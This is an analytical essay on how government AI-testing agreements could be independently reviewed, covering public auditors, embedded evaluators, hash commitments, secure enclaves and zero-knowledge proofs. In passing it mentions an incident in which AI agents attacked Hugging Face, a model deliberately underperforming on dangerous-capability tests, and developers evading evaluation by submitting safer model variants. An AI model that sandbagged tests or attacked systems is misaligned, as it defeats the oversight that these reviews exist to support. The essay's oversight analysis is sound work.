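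The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2024) examined the same contracts from a member state's side. It reconstructed the negotiations of 2020 and 2021, which took place mainly behind closed doors, and assessed whether the Dutch government had used its best efforts to get enough effective and tested vaccines. It also examined whether the government had considered price transparency and accountability, according to the court's *Support for vulnerable countries had only limited success* (2024). For an AI agreement, this approach doesn't require either government to admit the other's auditors, because each can open its files to its own auditors.

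#### What the Commission withheld, and what the courts decided

The European auditors reported that they had received the relevant Commission documents except those about President Ursula von der Leyen's part in preliminary negotiations with Pfizer/BioNTech. Those talks preceded the largest contract, for up to 1.8 billion doses. The auditors could read the contract but could not check how its most important terms were agreed.

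The Commission had published redacted versions of the contracts, and members of the European Parliament and private citizens later sued for fuller ones in two related cases. In July 2024 the General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled partly in their favour. It held that the Commission had not adequately justified hiding clauses on compensating manufacturers for legal claims. It also held that the Commission should not have removed the negotiators' names from their conflict-of-interest declarations, because the public needed the names to check for conflicts. The court let other redactions stand.

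In May 2025 the same court annulled the Commission's refusal to give a *New York Times* journalist text messages between von der Leyen and Pfizer's chief executive. The court found that the Commission had not credibly explained its claim not to have the messages, but the ruling did not produce them.

As in the Protect Democracy case, the judges only had to decide what the public could see, while the auditors assessed whether the Commission had bought vaccines well.

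### Reviewers who work with AI companies

The closest AI equivalents cover only the companies' side. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups, published reports on an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent investigators can add a lot to a developer's account, but an investigation of agents' behaviour does not cover how officials tested the model or what they did with the results.

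Investigators also need detailed records. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the AP that testers can miss a serious mistake if they check only an agent's final answer, and that they have to examine every step. A reviewer who receives only a developer's summary of an incident can miss serious mistakes for the same reason.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. These evaluators could in principle learn a lot about a testing agreement, such as when the company gave officials a model, which safeguards it had switched off, what officials reported back, and what engineers then changed. That would help establish whether the developer complied. It would also partly help establish whether the agreement had any effect, because internal records might show whether staff knew about a flaw before officials reported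 it.

The evaluators could not see how officials reached their decisions or whether they treated another developer better. The nondisclosure rules in the June executive order might also prevent a company from showing evaluators its dealings with the government. It is unclear whether a promise of access to the company's safety work includes those dealings, and the companies could clarify this by stating whether the promise covers government testing.

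The external auditors under the September White House accord examine the companies' internal controls, not the government's conduct under the Voluntary AI Framework or the CAISI agreements. They could find that a company follows its own rules perfectly even if officials keep its models too long or favour its competitors.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the AP report what role government testing has if companies are also encouraged to hire outside evaluators. The two could complement each other, but more auditors inside companies would not make up for the government having none.

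### Public auditors who could examine the agreements

Three public auditors could examine the government's side of the testing agreements. None of them appears to have published an audit of those agreements.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Agencies must give it the records it needs, and it can sue if they refuse. The GAO can start an audit itself, but it usually acts when a law or a congressional committee requires it to. A committee that wants to know why CAISI stopped publishing its reports could therefore ask the GAO to examine the agreements too.

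The GAO can sue for records, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the budget director can also block a lawsuit by certifying that the government could withhold the record under certain FOIA exemptions, including Exemption 5, and that disclosure could substantially impair government operations. The government has already claimed Exemption 5 for the framework. Records of the NSA's part in choosing covered models may be the hardest to get, because the NSA is an intelligence agency.

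The Commerce Department's inspector general has a right to the department's records and can subpoena documents from companies. These powers cover CAISI and its agreements, but not the NSA, which has its own inspector general, or the White House, which has none.

That gap has become more important. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Moving decisions to the White House would take them away from the only inspector general whose job clearly includes CAISSI.

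In Britain, the National Audit Office (NAO) can examine whether departments use their resources economically, efficiently and effectively. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the NAO can ask for AISI's records, including the access terms it has agreed with developers. The NAO cannot question the merits of the government's policy objectives, so it could ask whether testers got enough time to do useful work, but not whether Britain should have chosen voluntary testing over regulation.

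| Reviewer | Government's side | Companies' side |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Yes, with exceptions for intelligence and some internal records | Limited |
| Commerce inspector general | Commerce Department only | Documents, by subpoena |
| NAO | UK AISI and its department | Mainly what companies have given the department |
| METR and Redwood Research | No | One incident |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Whatever the company agrees to show |
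| Auditors under the White House accord | No | Internal controls |

### Five tests of independence

The cases suggest five tests of whether a closed review is independent enough to rely on.

Whoever appoints a reviewer can choose someone sympathetic. Liberty respected Anderson but objected that he had already expressed a firm view in favour of bulk interception, which made his conclusion seem decided in advance. Protection from dismissal matters as much, because whoever can dismiss a reviewer can punish an unwelcome finding. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, whereas the head of the GAO has a 15-year term and only Congress can remove them.

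A reviewer who depends on the reviewed party for future work has a reason to be lenient. A company that hires its own auditor creates this problem, although a long contract that the company cannot easily cancel would reduce it.

**Access by right.** The reviewer should decide which records to examine. Suppose that officials have 40 evaluations on file and developers gave testers less access than promised in eight of them. (These numbers are invented.) If the reviewer draws ten files at random, the probability of finding at least one of the eight is

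1 − C(32,10)/C(40,10) ≈ 92%,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k files from n. If officials choose the ten files, they can easily avoid all eight. With only 40 files, a reviewer should probably ask for all of them.

Officials need a chance to remove real secrets before a review is published, but they should not be able to delete criticism. Anderson's terms gave the prime minister the final decision over what was published, and the review worked because the government did not use this power to suppress his conclusions. A safer rule would let officials object to particular facts and let someone else settle any dispute.

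A reviewer who asks for a document and doesn't get it should be free to tell the public. Otherwise readers will assume the reviewer saw everything relevant.

The next table applies these tests. CAISSI cannot independently review agreements to which it is a party, but the table includes it because its test results are evidence about the agreements.

| Reviewer | Appointment | Funding | Access by right | Control of publication | Freedom to record refusals |
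|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | Government, in consultation with the opposition | Government | Guaranteed for one review | Prime minister had the final say | Apparently yes |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | Permanent body with secure terms | State budget | Yes | Auditors, within secrecy rules | Yes |
| European Court of Auditors | Permanent body with fixed terms | EU budget | Yes, but the Commission withheld some records | Auditors, within secrecy rules | Yes, and they used it |
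| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the company's agreement | Unclear | Depends on the company's agreement | Unclear | Unclear |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Company | Company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| CAISSI | Administration | Federal budget | No, developers volunteer access | Administration | Unclear |

The permanent auditors do best, but the vaccine case shows that a legal right to records does not guarantee getting them. The unclear entries for AI reviewers could improve quickly if companies published their contracts with those reviewers, with commercial details removed.

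#### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI has become less independent by several of these tests. In April 2026 the White House asked the centre's director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times. Later directors may hesitate to publish something the White House dislikes, even if nobody orders them not to.

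The two former officials who told the Associated Press about the request for informal reports to the White House spoke anonymously to protect current staff. CNA's account of the planned move relies on reporting by The Information. It is consistent with what the officials said but may describe a separate arrangement.

A president's advisers have good reason to want early news of a dangerous model, and reporting to the White House does not prove that anyone has changed a finding. But Cairncross, one of the two officials in CNA's account, was among those who reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, and his office refused to release the framework. If the same people hear the results first and control what the public learns, outsiders have little protection against selective disclosure.

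Informal reporting also makes a later audit harder. An inspector general can compare a draft report with the final version, but may find no record of a phone call in which someone suggested softening the draft. Staff could guard against this simply by logging each contact with the White House about a test result and keeping every draft.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the AP that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion. That framing would make closed review more necessary, since fewer people could read the results, but it could also give officials more grounds to deny reviewers access.

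### How much trust a closed review requires

One objection to closed review is that the public still has to trust someone. People who don't believe officials that the framework is sound may not believe a reviewer whom officials have cleared, briefed and supervised. The reviewer may also adopt the officials' outlook after working closely with them, or lack the expertise to notice what the officials have left out.

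Closed reviewers sometimes reach conclusions that governments dislike. The Dutch auditors found that the health ministry had failed to achieve five of 13 recommended prices. In the United States, according to Anderson, two review bodies found that the bulk collection of domestic telephone records had been of very limited use, and Congress later ended it. One of them, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, found a different surveillance programme valuable, so it was not simply hostile to the agencies. These cases show that access to secrets doesn't always make reviewers compliant, but not how often it does.

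A better answer to the objection is that much of a closed review can be public. Liberty was able to find serious weaknesses in Anderson's review without seeing any secret evidence because he had published his terms of reference, his advisers' backgrounds, his timetable and his criteria. The European auditors told readers which group of documents they had not received. In both cases, people who distrusted the conclusions could argue about something more specific than the reviewers' honesty.

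From the published method, readers could see that Anderson's team had examined about 60 case studies, but not whether the team had understood them correctly or whether the agencies had other, less successful cases. Only another person with access could check either point. Governments could allow a second reviewer, chosen by the opposition or a legislature, to re-examine a random sample of the same files and publish any disagreement.

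For an AI testing agreement, the reviewer could publish the questions they set out to answer, how they chose the files, how many people they interviewed on each side, and what changes officials required before publication. They could also list the kinds of records they requested and say which they received. If even the description of a missing record were secret, they could still publish the number of refusals and who made them.

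## What technical proofs can establish without showing the documents

A second reviewer can check the first, but the public still has to trust whoever checks last. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this the recursive oversight problem and argues that cryptography can solve part of it by letting people audit information they cannot see.

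Three cryptographic tools could help with testing agreements. A hash commitment is a published fingerprint of a document that can later be used to check whether anyone has changed the text. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run a test while hiding the questions from the developer and the model from the testers. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data.

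### Structured transparency

An arrangement has structured transparency if it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can learn what, when they can learn it, and what they can do with it. Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts, which apply to a testing agreement as follows:

- Input privacy: the model and the test questions stay hidden while the test runs.
- Output privacy: readers of the result cannot use it to work out the hidden material. (Differential privacy belongs here.)
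- Input verification: people can check that a text or a model is the one it is supposed to be.
- Output verification: people can check that the test ran as agreed and that nobody altered the result.
- Flow governance: no party can change the rules alone.

| Tool | Main parts it serves | A fact it could prove | A fact it could not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Input verification | The text has not changed since officials published its fingerprint | The terms are adequate |
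| Secure enclave | Input privacy, output verification | A given test ran on a given version of a model | The developer submitted the right model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Input privacy, input and output verification | A score passed a secret threshold | The test measures danger |

The framework addresses how an agreement is run, not whether its goals are good. Officials could use all three tools perfectly to run an agreement that favours large companies, and Trask and colleagues warn that whoever designs such a system may have different ideals from the people it affects.

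### Hash commitments

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string, or to recover a text from its string except by guessing.

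Officials could commit to the Voluntary AI Framework like this:

1. They choose a long random number and join it to the finished text.
2. They calculate the hash of the two together and publish only that.
3. When they eventually release the text, they also release the random number.
4. Anyone can repeat the calculation. If the result matches the published hash, the text is the one officials had on the day they published it.

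The random number matters because people might otherwise guess the text. Companies that commented on a draft could know nearly all the wording. If someone were missing only three numbers: the length of the review (1 to 30 days), the maximum number of trusted partners (1 to 100) and the deadline for deleting the model (1 to 365 days), there would be 30 × 100 × 365 = 1,095,000 possible texts. A laptop could hash them all within minutes and find the one that matched. Adding a random number of 256 binary digits multiplies the possibilities by 2^256, or about 10^77, which makes guessing infeasible.

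However, the random number makes it harder for outsiders to authenticate a leak. A journalist with a leaked copy of the framework could check it against a plain hash, but would also need the random number to check it against a hash that includes one.

If officials in the Protect Democracy case had published a hash of the document, including any classification markings, on July 31, its eventual release would show whether they had already classified it by then. Officials could also publish a new hash for each revision to show the public how often they had changed a framework they describe as still evolving. If they hashed each clause separately, they could release some clauses early and prove that those had not changed.

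The hash does not prove that officials follow the document they hashed. Officials could also hash several versions and later reveal the most flattering one, unless they had to publish a numbered list with one hash per version. If officials gave developers the random number, the developers could check the hash against the text they had agreed to, and officials could then get away with a false hash only if every developer kept quiet.

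Anthropic already uses hashes in its public ledger of software vulnerabilities. Each entry is a hash of one finding's details, and the company discloses more as the finding moves through the disclosure process. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the company calculated or listed the hash. The hash therefore proves to outsiders only that the details existed by the day it was made public. Similarly, if an agency hashed an agreement months after signing it, the hash would not prove what the agreement said during those months.

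### Secure enclaves

If evaluators send their test questions through a developer's ordinary service, the developer can read them. Giving evaluators the model weights instead would keep the questions private, but the evaluators could then leak the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people often overlook evaluators' need for privacy, and that without it, their independence and results are hard to trust.

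Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an enclave can protect both sides:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognize the chip's digital signature.
2. Someone starts the enclave, usually on a cloud company's computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the cloud company cannot read it.
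3. The chip hashes the software in the enclave and signs the hash. This signed record is called an attestation.
4. The developer and the testers each check that the hash matches software they have agreed to trust. Only then do they send in the model and the questions, both encrypted.
5. Once both sides have approved the test, the enclave runs it, releases only the agreed result and shuts down.

Either side may also want to hide some of its code. The proposed solution would let that side black out those parts, and the enclave would check that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

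The guarantee fails if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together to break it, or if someone finds a flaw in the chip or the software. Researchers have broken enclaves before. Running the same test on several manufacturers' chips would make the result more trustworthy, but it would also put the secrets at greater risk, because an attacker who broke any one of the chips could leak them.

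#### The right model and the only test

An attestation can include a hash of the model's weights, which identifies the exact version tested. The hash doesn't show that the public later got the same version. A developer could submit a more cautious model than the one it planned to sell, and every signature would still be valid.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show that the model serving the public is the one that was tested. The developer would also run its public service inside enclaves, and each answer would come with an attestation that the model had the same hash as the tested one. This would work in principle, but moving the whole service into enclaves is a lot to ask of a developer under a voluntary agreement.

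An attested test also doesn't prove that no other tests were run. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and then published the best result. A public log of every test started would make this kind of selective reporting much harder. The log should include unfinished tests because whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off, so a developer hosting its own test could stop one it expected to go badly.

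#### Demonstrations so far

The British institute tried an enclave in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data without sharing it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used no real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, and people spent 96% of that time agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The testers could also see the full design of the model, which a developer would normally want to hide.

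In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues ran three kinds of benchmark on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a public model from Meta, inside an enclave. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs these models, and produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. The paper reports that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but the prices it lists, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, give a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the same type of processor without an enclave. The researchers expect a version with suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary testing, but they did not build one.

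The experiment also shows how easily an attested test can be run on the wrong model. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, and the uncompressed model, run on the GPU, answered 58.9%. The enclave can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that the two are equally capable or dangerous.

The first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect came in 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on August 27 that outside evaluators had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. One set of questions came from a reserve that MLCommons, a benchmarking organization, had never shown to any model. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, handled these questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private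 questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial had not reached this central milestone because its model and data were public.

The August announcement says that Google cannot see the evaluators' prompts, but the technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, qualifies that claim. AVERI accepted the arrangement without being able to inspect all of the model's software, because removing Google's proprietary code from it would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matches the published source code. The test ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own services checked the attestation. Google also owned the model, which weakens the usual assumption that the cloud company has no strong reason to help one side cheat.

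The report contains no test scores, so it offers evidence that two organizations can agree to run such a test but none about Gemini's safety. Its figure of less than 5% extra computing comes from an earlier NVIDIA article, not from a measurement during the pilot. The model also fitted on a single GPU, whereas the largest models need many connected chips. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model's design.

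OpenMined also worked with the AI research group EleutherAI on a different kind of test, in which outsiders examined a private training dataset without getting a copy. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the test. Testers could use a similar method to check whether a developer had trained a model on their questions. But in OpenMined's usual process, described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), the model's owner approves each question before the researcher gets an answer. The owner can therefore refuse awkward questions, just as officials can limit an audit by choosing which files the auditor sees.

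#### American plans

CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study how to test AI systems when the models, data or benchmarks have to stay confidential, including for national security reasons. The announcement describes only aims. The examples it gives of what to measure are effects on the workforce and productivity, so the work may have little to do with the tests in CAISI's agreements with developers.

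Enclaves work well for tests that use a fixed list of questions. Tests like UK AISI's in July 2026, which gave models internet access, would be much harder to run inside a system that protects secrets by restricting outside connections. Where enclaves work, they weaken two of the reasons for keeping the terms of access secret, because they protect the developer's weights and the testers' questions even if those terms are public.

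### Zero-knowledge proofs

When someone shows a driver's licence to prove their age, they also reveal their name, address and exact date of birth. A zero-knowledge proof would establish only that they are old enough. In the same way, an agency could prove that a model's score on a safety test passed a secret threshold without revealing either number.

Suppose the score is 83 and the threshold is 70. (These numbers are invented.) The agency first publishes a commitment to each number, using a type of commitment that allows arithmetic on hidden values. It then has to prove that the difference, 13, is not negative. It can do this by writing the difference in binary:

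13 = 8 + 4 + 1 = 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀,

where every b is either 0 or 1. A number b is 0 or 1 exactly when b(b − 1) = 0, so the claim becomes eight equations: one for the sum and one for each of the seven digits. If the score had been 60, the difference would have been −10, and no choice of zeros and ones would have satisfied them all.

The agency also commits to the digits. The checker then sends a random challenge, and the agency replies with values that combine the hidden numbers with fresh random ones, which keep the checker from learning the score. If the equations hold, the replies fit the commitments. If not, the agency would have to be extraordinarily lucky to pass. Many modern systems derive the challenge from a hash of the commitments, so the agency can publish one proof that anybody can check later.

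Because the agency committed to a threshold, it cannot quietly lower that threshold after seeing the score. But the proof would be just as valid if the agency had set the threshold at 5 from the start or used a test that any model would pass. It would also be valid if the model had deliberately performed badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

#### Proving where the score came from

The eight equations also don't show that 83 was the model's score. The testers could sign the score, or an enclave could attest to it, but then the public would have to trust the testers or the chip. The purely mathematical alternative is to prove every step of the model's calculations.

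In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used zk-SNARKs on a sample of real models to show that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score. A zk-SNARK is a compact zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on similar proofs for large language models, explains that someone without the developer's computing power can still check such proofs.

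However, both papers use public test inputs. A government would have to hide its inputs too, which is possible in principle but complicates the proof.

The larger obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters (weights). At 300 seconds each, 1,000 questions would take about three and a half days on one system. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model 100 times larger would need almost a year, far beyond the 30 days in the June executive order. More machines could shorten this but would cost more. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes enclaves for a different purpose, calls such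 proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

Anchuri and colleagues offer a method that checks samples of the calculation instead of all of it, which cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds. The assurance is weaker because it relies on statistical properties of neural networks. For a testing agreement, the practical choice for now is probably to prove simple facts about a signed score, such as whether it passed a threshold, and to rely on an enclave or a human reviewer for the score itself.

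### A fixed date for publication

Officials could also promise to publish an agreement on a particular date. This requires no special software and eventually gives the public the terms themselves, which none of the three tools can provide. Anyone could then judge the agreement's design and compare its terms with any available records of the parties' conduct.

The main disadvantage is that the information may arrive too late to matter. CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements by May 2026, so a two-year delay would have revealed the original terms only after new ones had replaced them. A delay of six months or a year would be more useful. Officials could publish the superseded 2024 agreements now, since most of their clauses seem unlikely to still be sensitive.

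A government can also easily miss a publication date. A later administration might refuse to publish the text, or might classify it before that date. Writing the date into the agreement or a law would make this harder. So would giving a copy to an independent body with instructions to release it, although that body could not release a classified text on its own authority.

Delayed publication and a hash commitment work well together. The hash lets readers check that the text was not altered before its release, and a set release date commits the parties to publishing it. Announcing both on the day of signing would take almost no effort and reveal none of the terms, so a government could not justify refusing by the need to protect trade secrets or test questions.
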